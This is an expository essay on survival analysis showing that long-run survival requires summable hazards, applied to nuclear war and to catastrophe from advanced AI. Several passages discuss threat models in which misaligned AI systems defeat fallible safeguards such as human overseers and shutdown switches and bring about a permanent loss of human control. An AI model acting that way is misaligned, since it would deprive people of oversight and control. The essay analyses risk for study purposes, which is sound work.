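# When Falling Catastrophe Risk Is Enough for Long-Run Survival: The Summability Condition and Advanced AI

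## Hazard rates, survival and the argument that catastrophe is inevitable

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long something lasts before a particular event ends it. Actuaries apply it to human lives and engineers to machine parts. Writers on existential risk apply it to civilisation, where the event is a catastrophe that humanity can suffer only once. Such a catastrophe is not inevitable just because it could strike in any year of an endless future. As long as no single year makes it certain, the chance of escaping it forever is above zero exactly when the yearly probabilities, each given survival until that year, add up to a finite total over all future years. Mathematicians call such a list of probabilities summable. The condition matters for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because a falling risk may or may not meet it, and the two kinds of decline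 can look much the same for decades.

The catastrophe has to be an irreversible event that happens at most once. Extinction would qualify, and so would permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Writers define the catastrophe differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. They count only the first three as failures to survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which humanity might survive, from a permanent endpoint, which humanity might also reach through gradual disempowerment without any such catastrophe. The arithmetic works for any of these outcomes, provided that the definition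 of the event stays the same throughout and the event has a date. For a gradual loss of control, the date would be the period in which recovery became impossible.

Irreversibility also rules out much of the trial and error that usually makes a technology safe. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that most current technologies went through many errors, including plane crashes and rocket explosions. AI systems able to gain power and keep it would leave far less room for such errors. Developers could still learn from near misses, but after an irreversible catastrophe it would be too late to apply what they learned.

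### Hazard, survival probability and cumulative hazard

We can divide the future into periods, such as years. The hazard of a period is the probability that the catastrophe happens in that period, given that it has not happened before. The survival probability at a given time is the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by then. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the hazards up to that time.

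Suppose the hazards in three successive periods are 10%, 5% and 2%. Humanity must survive each period in turn, so its chance of surviving all three is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.8379.

| Period | Hazard | Survival probability at end of period | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 5% | 85.5% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2% | 83.8% | 0.17 |

The chance that the catastrophe has happened by the end of the third period is 16.2%, slightly less than the cumulative hazard of 0.17. The sum is larger because it counts the second period's 5% in full, although in a tenth of cases the catastrophe has already happened and cannot happen again. The cumulative hazard is therefore an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It can exceed 1 over a long enough time, so it is not itself a probability.

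In the continuous version, the hazard is a rate at each instant, and the cumulative hazard is the integral of that rate over time. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, originally an internal paper at the Future of Humanity Institute, defines the hazard at time t as −S′(t)/S(t), where S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t. S(t) therefore equals e raised to the power of minus the cumulative hazard.

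The long-run survival probability is the limit of the survival probability as time goes to infinity. This limit always exists because the survival probability can only fall or stay level. The dispute is over whether it is zero.

### What a constant hazard does

If the hazard is 1% every year, the probability of surviving n years is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% after 10 years, just under 50% after 69 years, 37% after 100 years and about 0.004%, or one in 23,000, after 1,000 years. The long-run survival probability, which is the limit as n grows, is zero.

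Cutting the hazard to 0.1% a year greatly extends how long a civilisation is likely to survive, but its chance of surviving indefinitely is still zero. The probability of survival now falls to 37% after 1,000 years instead of 100. Under a constant hazard, past survival also doesn't improve future odds. A civilisation that has survived its first century at 1% a year has the same 37% chance of surviving the next one.

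This is a fair model for some dangers. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* uses it for the natural background risk from asteroids and supernovas. If disasters arrive at a steady rate λ and each has the same probability p of causing extinction, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−pλt). In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found roughly that pattern in the fossil record, with constant extinction rates within families, though some later data on marine plankton fit a slowly changing rate better. None of this evidence concerns a danger that people create and can reduce.

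### Snow's certainty and Hellman's revolver

The argument that small risks make disaster certain over time became prominent in the debate over nuclear weapons. According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow concluded in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". In his speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow actually said that if enough states make enough of these weapons, some will blow up through accident, folly or madness, and that scientists know this "with the certainty of statistical truth". He said that restricting nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, carried a finite risk. If the arms race instead accelerated and more countries joined it, he said, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most.

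No nuclear weapon has gone off in war or by accident since then. That is weak evidence against Snow, because his forecast was conditional and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did sign a partial test ban in 1963. His ten-year deadline is harder to defend. One can argue from accumulating chances that a bomb will eventually go off without knowing how large those chances are, but setting a date requires numbers, and Snow gave none.

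Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer and an inventor of public-key cryptography, set the argument out more carefully in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985). He described the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move in both directions. It entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and left it in 1918 and 1945. Once nuclear weapons existed, he proposed, we should assume that global war is an "absorbing state", a state with no way out.

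Hellman compared deterrence to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the player has a 16.7% chance of dying on the first pull, 66.5% within six pulls and 97.4% within twenty. In a later essay, *Nuclear War*, he considered a revolver with 600 chambers. The player can expect to live a hundred times as long as with six, but still dies eventually. Someone who pulls the trigger once a day has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, a 54% chance of surviving a year and a 0.2% chance of surviving ten. For Hellman, the trigger pulls included small wars that might draw in the superpowers, missiles that went off course, and the 3,703 low-level false alerts that the United States recorded in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He thought that halving the arsenals from 50,000 weapons to 25,000 would leave the outcome just as inevitable.

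This is all correct for a revolver whose cylinder stays the same. But Hellman also wrote that it makes no difference "whether the probability varies with time", and that war is inevitable as long as its probability stays above zero. Both claims are false as stated, and the inevitability argument for AI has the same gap.

The Strategist makes a different objection, that coin flips are independent and human affairs are not. The risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. But multiplying hazards does not require independence, since each hazard is already conditional on everything that has happened up to that period. The example does show that a hazard can fall in response to events, but not that it will fall far enough for long-run survival.

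### The same argument for advanced AI

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many developers will go on building AI systems powerful enough to cause the catastrophe.
2. They will do so for a very large number of years.
3. Each time someone deploys such a system, there is some chance that it is dangerously misaligned (that is, it pursues goals that conflict with human survival or control) and that the safeguards fail to stop it.
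4. These chances do not fall fast enough for their total over all future years to be finite.
5. Therefore the catastrophe will happen sooner or later, with probability one.

The closest published statement is in *AI Survival Stories*, where Cappelen and colleagues ask whether human oversight could keep people safe from powerful, misaligned systems for thousands of years. They support the first premise by arguing that AI development is a race, so a developer that stops leaves its rivals creating the same risk. They support the second by arguing that researchers who have a safe system will use the opportunity to build a more powerful one. The third rests on what they call bottlenecking. Safeguards depend on fallible parts, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch, and each part leaves some risk. Small risks then build up across many somewhat independent systems.

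Cumulative risk can build up quickly. If twenty developers each deploy one new system a year, and each deployment independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the hazard is only about 0.2% a year, but the probability of surviving 1,000 years is about 14%. This figure depends on the deployments being independent. If all the systems shared a design that was either safe or fatal from the start, surviving the first deployment would show that the rest were safe, and the hazard would drop to zero.

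Cappelen and colleagues do not draw conclusion 5. They argue that the probability of destruction within a few thousand years is high, but only if three other protections have already failed: scientific barriers to powerful AI, a ban on building it, and success in giving it harmless goals. If each of the four protections had an even chance of working, given that the earlier ones had failed, their estimate of the overall probability of destruction would be 6.25%.

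Others start from the premise that failure is inevitable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's "Fundamental Thesis of Security", which says that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system has not failed should "just wait longer". In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) assume "Certain Failure" and argue that safety measures may do harm by postponing the first failure until AI is more powerful, much as chalk helps a doomed rock climber get higher before falling. However, they define failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and such an event could be certain even if the long-run survival probability were well above zero.

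One reason to doubt the third premise is that deployment is a choice. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes, and that caution becomes more likely as the stakes rise. The race between developers may be a good reply, but it shows at most that some hazard will remain each year, so the conclusion still needs the fourth premise.

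Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne defend something close to that premise, which they call Equilibrium Fluctuation. They grant that AI might help to make AI safer and that safety might be ahead most of the time. But they expect new capabilities to bring spells of danger before safety catches up, and they expect these spells to accumulate. If each spell carries a 2% hazard and there is no hazard in between, the probability of surviving a hundred spells is 13%. Longer gaps between spells only postpone this decline, as long as the spells never stop and never become less dangerous. If each spell were half as dangerous as the last, however, their hazards would never add up to more than 4%. Fluctuation alone is no reason to think that the hazards cannot shrink in this way. Bottlenecking might be a reason, if Cappelen and colleagues are right that there is a realistic hard cap on how reliable the fallible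 parts can become.

### How an endless sum can be finite

Infinitely many positive numbers can have a finite total. In the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., each term is half the one before, and the running totals are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. Each new term halves the distance left to 1, so the running total gets as close to 1 as anyone likes and never passes it. When mathematicians say that the infinite sum equals 1, they mean that the running totals approach 1.

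With a constant hazard, by contrast, the running total grows without limit. The sum 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/100 + ... reaches 1 after a hundred terms and 100 after ten thousand, and it eventually passes any number. Terms that shrink towards zero may or may not have a finite total. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... shrink towards zero, but their running total still grows without limit.

In a variant of Hellman's revolver, the gun holds one bullet and has four chambers for the first pull, eight for the second, and twice as many again for each later pull. Every pull can kill, but the risk halves each time. The probability of survival is 75% after one pull, 66% after two and 62% after three, and it never drops below about 57.8%, so a player who keeps pulling the trigger forever has a better than even chance of never being shot.

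A hazard that starts at 1% and halves every year never reaches zero, but it adds up to only 2% over all time, so the long-run survival probability is at least 98%. The physicist Richard Garwin reached a similarly reassuring result for a slower decline. Campaigners for nuclear abolition have sometimes made the opposite claim. The Strategist, which also quotes Garwin, reports their reasoning that even if we halved the risk every year, we could never get it to zero.

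## Proving when survival forever is possible

The proof that long-run survival depends on a finite total takes only school algebra and one fact about the exponential function.

Let hₙ be the hazard of period n. The probability of surviving the first n periods is the product Sₙ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)...(1 − hₙ), and the cumulative hazard is the sum Hₙ = h₁ + h₂ + ... + hₙ. As n grows, Sₙ falls towards the long-run survival probability S, while Hₙ rises towards a total H, which may be infinite.

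**If every hazard is below 1, then S is above zero exactly when H is finite.**

The condition that every hazard is below 1 rules out the trivial case in which a single period of certain catastrophe makes S zero, even if all the other hazards are tiny.

### An infinite total drives survival to zero

For every number x, 1 − x is at most e^(−x). The curve e^(−x) bends upwards, and the straight line 1 − x is tangent to it at x = 0, so the line stays below the curve everywhere else. At x = 0.1, the line is at 0.9 and the curve is at about 0.905. At x = 0.5, they are at 0.5 and about 0.607.

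We can apply this to each factor of the survival probability. Since 1 − h₁ is at most e^(−h₁), 1 − h₂ is at most e^(−h₂), and so on, the product of the factors is at most the product of the exponentials. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

Sₙ ≤ e^(−Hₙ).

The survival probability is below 0.7% once the cumulative hazard passes 5, and below 0.005% once it passes 10. If the total hazard is infinite, the cumulative hazard eventually passes every number, so the survival probability converges to zero, even if the individual hazards shrink towards zero.

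### A finite total leaves a positive chance

The other half of the proof needs a lower limit on survival. For two hazards a and b,

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab,

which is at least 1 − (a + b). Multiplying by a third factor, 1 − c, takes away c times a product that is itself no larger than 1, so it takes away at most c. The same goes for every later factor. Therefore Sₙ ≥ 1 − Hₙ, however many periods there are.

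If H is below 1, this already proves that S is positive. If H is 1 or more, 1 − H is zero or negative and proves nothing, so we have to split the future into two parts.

1. Because H is finite, the running total gets as close to H as we like. We can therefore choose a period K after which all the remaining hazards together come to less than 1/2.
2. The lower limit, applied to those remaining hazards alone, shows that a civilisation that survives to the end of period K has at least a 1/2 chance of surviving everything afterwards.
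3. The chance of reaching the end of period K is a product of finitely many positive factors, so it is positive.
4. S is therefore at least half of a positive number, which completes the proof.

Suppose that the first three hazards are 50%, 40% and 30%, the fourth is 10%, and each later one is half the one before. The total, H, is 1.4, so 1 − H is negative and useless as a lower bound. But the chance of surviving the first three periods is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%, and the later hazards add up to only 0.2. The chance of surviving all the later hazards is therefore at least 80%, so S is at least 16.8%. Applying the exponential limit to the later hazards shows that S is at most 17.2%.

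In *A product-sum lemma*, Balázs proves this half slightly differently. He uses the fact that 1 − x is at least e^(−2x) for any x between 0 and nearly 0.8. If no hazard is above 50%, then S is at least e^(−2H). In the example this guarantees only 6%, but the calculation requires only the total and the largest hazard. Balázs also assumes that the hazards tend to zero. This loses no generality, because hazards that do not tend to zero have an infinite total, and the first half of the proof covers that case.

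Since K can be as late as we like, whether S is positive does not depend on any finite stretch of time. A century with a hazard of 50% a decade would cut the chance of long-run survival by a factor of about a thousand, but it could not make a positive chance zero. If later hazards add up to infinity, the chance is zero even after a century of perfect safety.

### How closely the total fixes the chance of survival

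The two halves of the proof together give upper and lower limits on long-run survival:

1 − H ≤ S ≤ e^(−H).

| Total hazard H | Lower limit on S | Upper limit on S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 0.2 | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 5.0% |

When the total hazard H is small, the gap between the limits is roughly half the square of H. If we can show that all future hazards add up to 0.05, we know the long-run survival probability to within about an eighth of a percentage point, even if we don't know how the risk is spread over time.

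For larger totals, S depends on how the hazard is spread out. A total of 0.5 in a single period leaves a 50% chance of survival. Splitting it into two periods of 25% raises that chance to 56.3%, and splitting it into ten periods of 5% raises it to 59.9%. With ever finer splits, the chance approaches an upper limit of 60.7%.

In continuous time the division is infinitely fine, and the upper limit becomes exact. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, derives the formula from the hazard rate, −S′(t)/S(t), which is minus the slope of the logarithm of S(t). Adding up the slopes from time 0, when survival is certain and the logarithm is zero, gives ln S(t) = −H(t), where H(t) is the integral of the hazard rate up to time t. Taking exponentials and letting t go to infinity,

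S = e^(−H).

In this version the theorem follows directly from the formula, since e^(−H) is positive for every finite H and tends to zero as H goes to infinity. The hazard rate may exceed 1. A constant rate r over one period gives a hazard of 1 − e^(−r), so a rate of 1 per year means a 63.2% chance of catastrophe within the year.

Total hazard can also be finite in everyday data. Rodríguez points out that some people never marry and some never leave their jobs, so the survival curve for "still single", for example, levels off above zero. The average waiting time is then infinite, because some people wait forever. The expected time until a catastrophe is likewise infinite whenever S is positive.

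Rodríguez also warns that the hazard among people who eventually experience an event is always higher than the hazard in the whole population. For example, in a sample of only people who eventually marry, the survival curve must fall to zero, so the cumulative hazard must be infinite. A historian who estimated the hazard of collapse only from civilisations that had collapsed would likewise be bound to get an infinite cumulative hazard, whatever the prospects of civilisations in general.

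### Why the proof does not need independence

Survival probabilities can be multiplied across periods, however strongly the periods are linked, because each hazard is already conditional on survival so far. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of surviving two periods is the chance of surviving the first times the chance of surviving the second given survival of the first. Repeating this step gives the product for any number of periods. Independence would be needed if the probabilities were unconditional. For example, the chance that two fair coins both land heads is 1/4 only if the first coin has no influence on the second.

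*Weak Independence of Events and the Converse of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma* (Biró and Curbelo, 2020) proves the theorem in this general form. For any sequence of events, each stage has a conditional probability that at least one event has happened by then, given that none had happened by the stage before. At least one event happens with probability one exactly when these conditional probabilities add up to infinity. The proof, adapted from one by the mathematician F. Thomas Bruss, places no restriction on how the events influence each other.

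### Why unconditional probabilities can mislead

A forecaster may instead give the unconditional probability, as seen from today, that the catastrophe will happen in a particular future year. This equals the hazard for that year multiplied by the chance of surviving until then, and it is the wrong probability to use in the theorem.

With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the unconditional probability of catastrophe is 1% in the first year, 0.99% in the second and 0.37% in the hundred-and-first. These probabilities shrink steadily and add up to 1, so catastrophe is certain eventually even though their total is finite. The unconditional probabilities of an event that can happen only once always have a finite total, because they add up to the probability that it ever happens. They can fall year after year in a forecast even if the hazard is not falling. Dividing each one by the probability of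 surviving until that year gives the hazard. For the hundred-and-first year, 0.37% divided by 36.6% is again 1%.

Unconditional probabilities also appear in the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two results about events that can recur, such as a safeguard failing in a given year.

- The first lemma says that if the unconditional probabilities have a finite total, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. It needs no independence. The chance that any event happens after period n is at most the sum of the remaining probabilities, and that sum shrinks to zero as n grows.
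- The second lemma says that if the total is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen.

The first lemma shows only that the number of events is finite, which is not enough when a single event is fatal. The second proves that catastrophe is inevitable, but only when the events are independent. Harvard University's *Borel Cantelli* and Durham University's *Sequences of events and their limits*, both lecture notes, use much the same counterexample to show why independence is needed.

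In a slightly altered version, we draw a single number U at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and use it for every event. Event n happens if U is below 1/(n + 1). For example, event 1 happens if U is below 1/2, and event 2 if U is below 1/3. The unconditional probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity. But if U is 1/2 or more, none of the events happens, because each event after the first requires a still smaller U. The chance that no event ever happens is therefore 1/2.

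Using the hazards gives the right answer. The first hazard is 1/2, and every later hazard is zero because surviving the first period means U is at least 1/2. The total is 1/2, and in this case S equals 1 − H exactly. If we drew a fresh number for every period instead, the events would be independent and each hazard would equal the unconditional probability. The survival probability after n periods would be 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

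| Period | Unconditional probability of the event | Hazard with one draw | Survival with one draw | Hazard with fresh draws | Survival with fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 50% | 1/3 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 50% | 1/4 | 25% |
| 99 | 1/100 | 0 | 50% | 1/100 | 1% |

The same unconditional probabilities can give a long-run survival probability of 50% or zero, depending on how the events are connected. With one draw, there are no events half the time, but the expected number is still infinite because very small values of U produce so many. If U is 0.03, for example, the first 32 events happen and no others do.

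In an even simpler case from Durham University, every event in the sequence is the same event. The earlier example of AI systems that share one design is such a case. If the design has a 10% chance of being fatal, the unconditional probabilities add up to infinity over endless deployments, but the chance of long-run survival is still 90%.

The second lemma doesn't require full independence. As Biró and Curbelo explain, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1959 that it also holds if each pair of events is independent or if the events make each other less likely. When the unconditional probabilities have an infinite total, survival forever is therefore possible only if some of the events tend to occur together. This matters for the argument of Cappelen and colleagues that small risks build up across many somewhat independent AI systems. If someone estimates each system's risk separately and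 adds up the results, the conclusion depends on how much the failures cluster. But if the estimates are hazards, each conditional on no earlier catastrophe, they already include the effect of clustering.

### Joseph Nye's objection

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who ran nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, argues in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) that the inevitability argument about nuclear war wrongly treats history as a series of coin flips. He reports that some advocates of abolition compare the risk of war to flipping a coin ten times, which gives a 99.9% chance of at least one head. They say that a 1% chance of nuclear war in forty years likewise becomes 99% after eight thousand years. The 99% figure is too high, because eight thousand years contain 200 periods of forty years, and at 1% each the chance of at least one war is 87%. Reaching 99% takes about 18,000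 years. This correction does not help the argument's opponents, because the probability still approaches 100% over time.

Nye replies that human affairs are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. The Cuban missile crisis changed the odds by teaching or terrifying the leaders who lived through it. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two.

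The possibility that a near miss will lead people to remove the danger is a good objection to assuming a constant hazard. Suppose that each year carries a 1% chance of war and a 9% chance of a near miss, and that the first near miss frightens leaders into removing the danger permanently. The near miss is nine times as likely as the war to come first, so the long-run survival probability is 90%. Assuming that the first year's 1% risk repeats forever would put it at zero.

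But the theorem also covers this case, because the hazards already account for all the dependence that Nye describes. The hazard in the second year is 0.91%, because some of the futures that survived the first year are already safe. By the eleventh year it is 0.37%. The hazards over all years add up to about 0.105, and the limits put S between 89.5% and 90.0%.

The example also assumes that the near miss removes the danger completely. If it only cut the hazard from 1% to a steady 0.1% a year, it would only delay catastrophe. Dependence can also increase the risk. A near miss might leave each side more suspicious of the other, or convince leaders that they can manage the next crisis too.

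Nye concedes that purely accidental war might fit the coin-flip model, but he replies that such wars are rare and might stay limited. Rarity alone does not help if the hazard stays constant. The second point is stronger, because a limited war might not be the irreversible catastrophe in question. Nye suggests that such a war could even prompt leaders to reduce the risk of a larger one, though they would still have to keep reducing it.

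Nye quotes Garwin's calculation for a risk that keeps falling, in which a 1% hazard falls by a fifth every year and the total comes to 0.05. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) worked out the general case in *The Probability of Nuclear War*. They found that if the yearly probability of war falls by a constant proportion, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting level. That probability goes to 1 if there is no reduction, or if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate.

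The theorem explains why that last result holds even though the risk falls every year. Suppose that a 1% hazard falls by 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third, and so on, with each cut half as large as the last. The hazard after many years is 1% multiplied by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × ..., a product of the same form as the survival probability. The cuts add up to a finite total, so by the theorem the product has a positive limit, about 0.65. The hazard therefore levels off at about 0.65% a year, so the sum of the hazards is infinite.

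## Testing whether a given decline is fast enough

The theorem turns a question about survival into a question about an infinite sum, which a few standard mathematical tests can answer for most declines anyone is likely to propose. The early hazards do not affect the answer. Doubling or halving every hazard does not change it either, though it can greatly change the chance of survival.

### The tests

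The first test is whether the hazard tends to zero. If it does not, the total is infinite. Any hazard with a floor (a positive level below which it never falls) fails this test, including the one in the last example, which levelled off at about 0.65% a year. A hazard that does tend to zero needs more testing, because its total may still be infinite. Kifowit and Stamps remark in *The Harmonic Series Diverges Again and Again* that few series illustrate this more clearly than the harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...).

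The next test uses the ratio of each period's hazard to the one before. If this ratio tends to a number below 1, the total is finite, because the hazards eventually shrink at least as fast as some geometric decline, in which every hazard is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the ratio tends to 1, the test is inconclusive.

To show that the total hazard is finite, the ratio test requires the ratio of each period's hazard to the previous period's to stay below some fixed number that is itself below 1. A ratio below 1 in every period is not enough, since any falling hazard has that. Under a harmonic decline, in which the hazard in period n is proportional to 1/n, the ratio is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, and 0.999 by the thousandth period. If the hazard is proportional to 1/n², the ratio at that point is 0.998. Both ratios tend to 1, but the total hazard is infinite under the harmonic decline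 and finite under the 1/n² decline.

A refinement, Raabe's test, separates these two cases by multiplying the proportional cut in each period by the number of periods so far. At the thousandth period, the product is just under 1 for the harmonic decline and just under 2 for 1/n². The total is finite if the product eventually stays above some fixed number greater than 1, and infinite if it eventually stays at or below 1. So a hazard on course for a finite total should, roughly, still be falling by more than 2% a year after fifty years and by more than 0.5% a year after two hundred. One year's figure can't show whether the total is finite, because a hazard that falls by 3% in its fiftieth year may have stopped falling by its sixtieth.

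Real hazards are unlikely to fall smoothly, so the comparison test is more useful for them. If a hazard is never higher than another one whose total is finite, its own total must be finite too. Suppose the hazard in year n jumps unpredictably between 0.5%/n² and 2%/n². The ratio of one year's hazard to the previous year's doesn't settle toward any value, so the ratio test can't be used. But the hazard never exceeds 2%/n², and those upper limits add up to about 3.3%, so the long-run survival probability is at least 96.7%. Likewise, a hazard that is never lower than one with an infinite total must also have an infinite total. But a hazard that stays below one with an infinite total may have either a finite or an infinite total.

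The comparison test only works with known cases to compare against, and the integral test is a way to find them. It represents the hazards as a row of bars, each one unit wide, with a smooth falling curve through their tops. The total area of the bars differs from the area under the curve by no more than the area of the first bar, so the two areas are either both finite or both infinite. For a power-law decline, where the hazard is proportional to 1/nᵖ, the area under the curve from 1 onwards is 1/(p − 1) if p is above 1 and infinite otherwise. When p is above 1, the sum of 1/nᵖ over all n therefore lies between 1/(p − 1) and 1/(p − 1) + 1. With p = 2 it lies between 1 and 2 (the exact value is about 1.645), and with p = 1.1 it lies between 10 and 11.

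### Two declines with exact answers

In two cases we can skip the tests and calculate the survival probability directly. In the first, the hazard in period n is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of surviving N periods is 1/(N + 1), as in the earlier example with a fresh random number for every period. Although the hazard tends to zero, the survival probability does too, falling to about one in a million after a million periods.

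Now square each of these hazards, so that they become 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of surviving period n is 1 − 1/(n + 1)², which we can write as

n/(n + 1) × (n + 2)/(n + 1).

Over N periods, the left-hand fractions multiply to 1/(N + 1), as before. The right-hand fractions are 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, and they multiply to (N + 2)/2. The probability of surviving N periods is therefore

(N + 2)/(2(N + 1)),

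which is 75% after one period, 66.7% after two and 50.5% after a hundred. It never falls below 50%. This civilisation faces a one in four chance of destruction in its first period and some danger in every later one, but has an even chance of lasting forever.

The difference comes from how much each doubling of the time span adds to the total. In the harmonic series, 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, because both are at least 1/4. The four terms from 1/5 to 1/8 also add up to more than 1/2, because each is at least 1/8, and so do the next eight terms. Every doubling adds at least 1/2, so the total grows without limit. With 1/n², each doubling adds about half as much as the one before, so the total stays finite.

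### Garwin's calculation and the halving fallacy

In the calculation by Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, the yearly hazard of nuclear war starts at 1% and falls by 20% each year, to 0.8%, 0.64% and so on. If all the hazards add up to T, those after the first year add up to 0.8T, so T = 1% + 0.8T, which gives T = 5%. The probability that war ever happens is slightly lower, at 4.9%.

The Strategist concludes from this that we can live moral lives with such a probability. That is reasonable for a 5% risk, but the 5% figure depends on a great deal of future work. On Garwin's schedule, the chance of nuclear war has to fall to about one in seven million in year 51 and about two in a trillion in year 101. It is hard to imagine anyone verifying such numbers for a world that still has nuclear weapons.

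The result is less fragile than this makes it sound, since 89% of the total hazard comes from the first ten years. If the hazard fell by 20% a year for the first ten cuts and by only 2% a year after that, the total would be 9.8% and the long-run survival probability about 90.6%. The later decline can be much slower than the early one without greatly reducing long-run survival, as long as the annual percentage decline does not shrink toward zero.

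The same method shows that halving the risk of war every year can keep the total risk low, even though, as campaigners for abolition object, the yearly risk never reaches zero. If T is the total hazard under yearly halving and h is this year's hazard, then T = h + T/2, so T = 2h. All later years together therefore add only as much hazard as this year alone. If this year's hazard is 1%, abolishing the danger at the end of the year leaves a total of 1%, while halving it every year forever leaves a total of 2%.

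Halving the hazard every year is fast enough even if the hazard starts very high. Suppose the chance of nuclear war this year were one in three, the low end of Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis. If people then halved it every year, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 47%.

If the annual hazard falls by the same proportion every year, the hazards over all years add up to the first year's hazard divided by that proportion. Avenhaus and colleagues calculated trade-offs between the starting probability and the rate of reduction, and stressed the importance of the rate. For example, a hazard that starts at 10% and halves every year leaves an 81% chance of long-run survival, while one that starts at only 1% but falls by 1% a year leaves a 37% chance.

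Avenhaus and colleagues' result for a steadily falling risk shows that war may never come even if its probability is above zero every year. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, nevertheless cites their paper to support the claim that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is "all but inevitable, given long enough". Rendall compares nuclear war to murder in a city with ten murders a year, where another killing is practically certain within a decade. But a steady murder rate is a constant hazard, and whether the risk of nuclear war is constant is the point in dispute.

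Much of Rendall's argument doesn't need the general claim. He usually adds a condition, such as "barring major change", and he considers the objection that his reasoning would make nuclear war inevitable whatever anyone does. He replies that political or technological change could make the weapons irrelevant, and that space colonies might eventually provide some protection. In each case, the hazard of a civilisation-ending war would fall. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar claim about near certainty over many years, but only for a "nondecreasing" annual likelihood, and adding that word would have repaired Rendall's premise.

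### Years at risk

A total hazard of 0.05 means little to most people. Eubanks (2008) offers a more intuitive measure, "years at risk", in *Survival Strategies*, which asks how anything from computer files to a civilisation could survive forever. Years at risk is the number of years at the first year's level of danger that would together be as dangerous as the whole infinite future.

He derives it from a convenient kind of decline. If p is the probability of surviving the first year, the probability of surviving year t, given survival until then, is p raised to the power bᵗ⁻¹, where b is between 0 and 1. Multiplying these probabilities adds the exponents, so the probability of surviving forever is p raised to the power 1 + b + b² + .... This exponent equals 1/(1 − b) and is the number of years at risk. With b = 0.6 it is 2.5, so surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years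 at the original risk.

For Garwin's decline, b is 0.8 and there are five years at risk. A civilisation that cuts a 1% hazard by a fifth every year has the same chance of lasting forever as one that faces a constant 1% hazard for five years and is then completely safe. That chance is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. (Eubanks's version makes the second year's hazard 0.801% instead of 0.8%, a difference too small to matter.) For declines of other shapes, Eubanks calculates the years at risk by dividing the logarithm of the long-run survival probability by the logarithm of the first year's survival probability.

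The measure separates the speed of a decline from its starting point. Five years at risk leave a 95.1% chance of survival if the first year's hazard is 1%, but only 59% if it is 10%. The number of years at risk also has no upper limit, even when the chance of surviving forever is above zero. Eubanks shows this with hazards roughly proportional to 1/n^(1+ε), where ε is a small positive number. The total of these hazards is always finite, but the years at risk are at least 1/ε, or about a hundred when ε = 0.01.

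### A hundred periods, a million and forever

The table compares seven declines that all start with a hazard of 1% in the first period. The total hazard is infinite for the first three and finite for the last four.

| Hazard in period n | Survival after 100 periods | After a million | Forever | Years at risk, if periods are years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 36.6% | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | 0 | infinite |
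| 1%/√n | 83.0% | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | infinite |
| 1%/n | 94.9% | 86.6% | 0 | infinite |
| 1%/n^1.01 | 95.0% | 87.4% | 36.6% | 100 |
| 1%/n² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 times the last | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 5 |
| 0.999 times the last | 38% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 997 |

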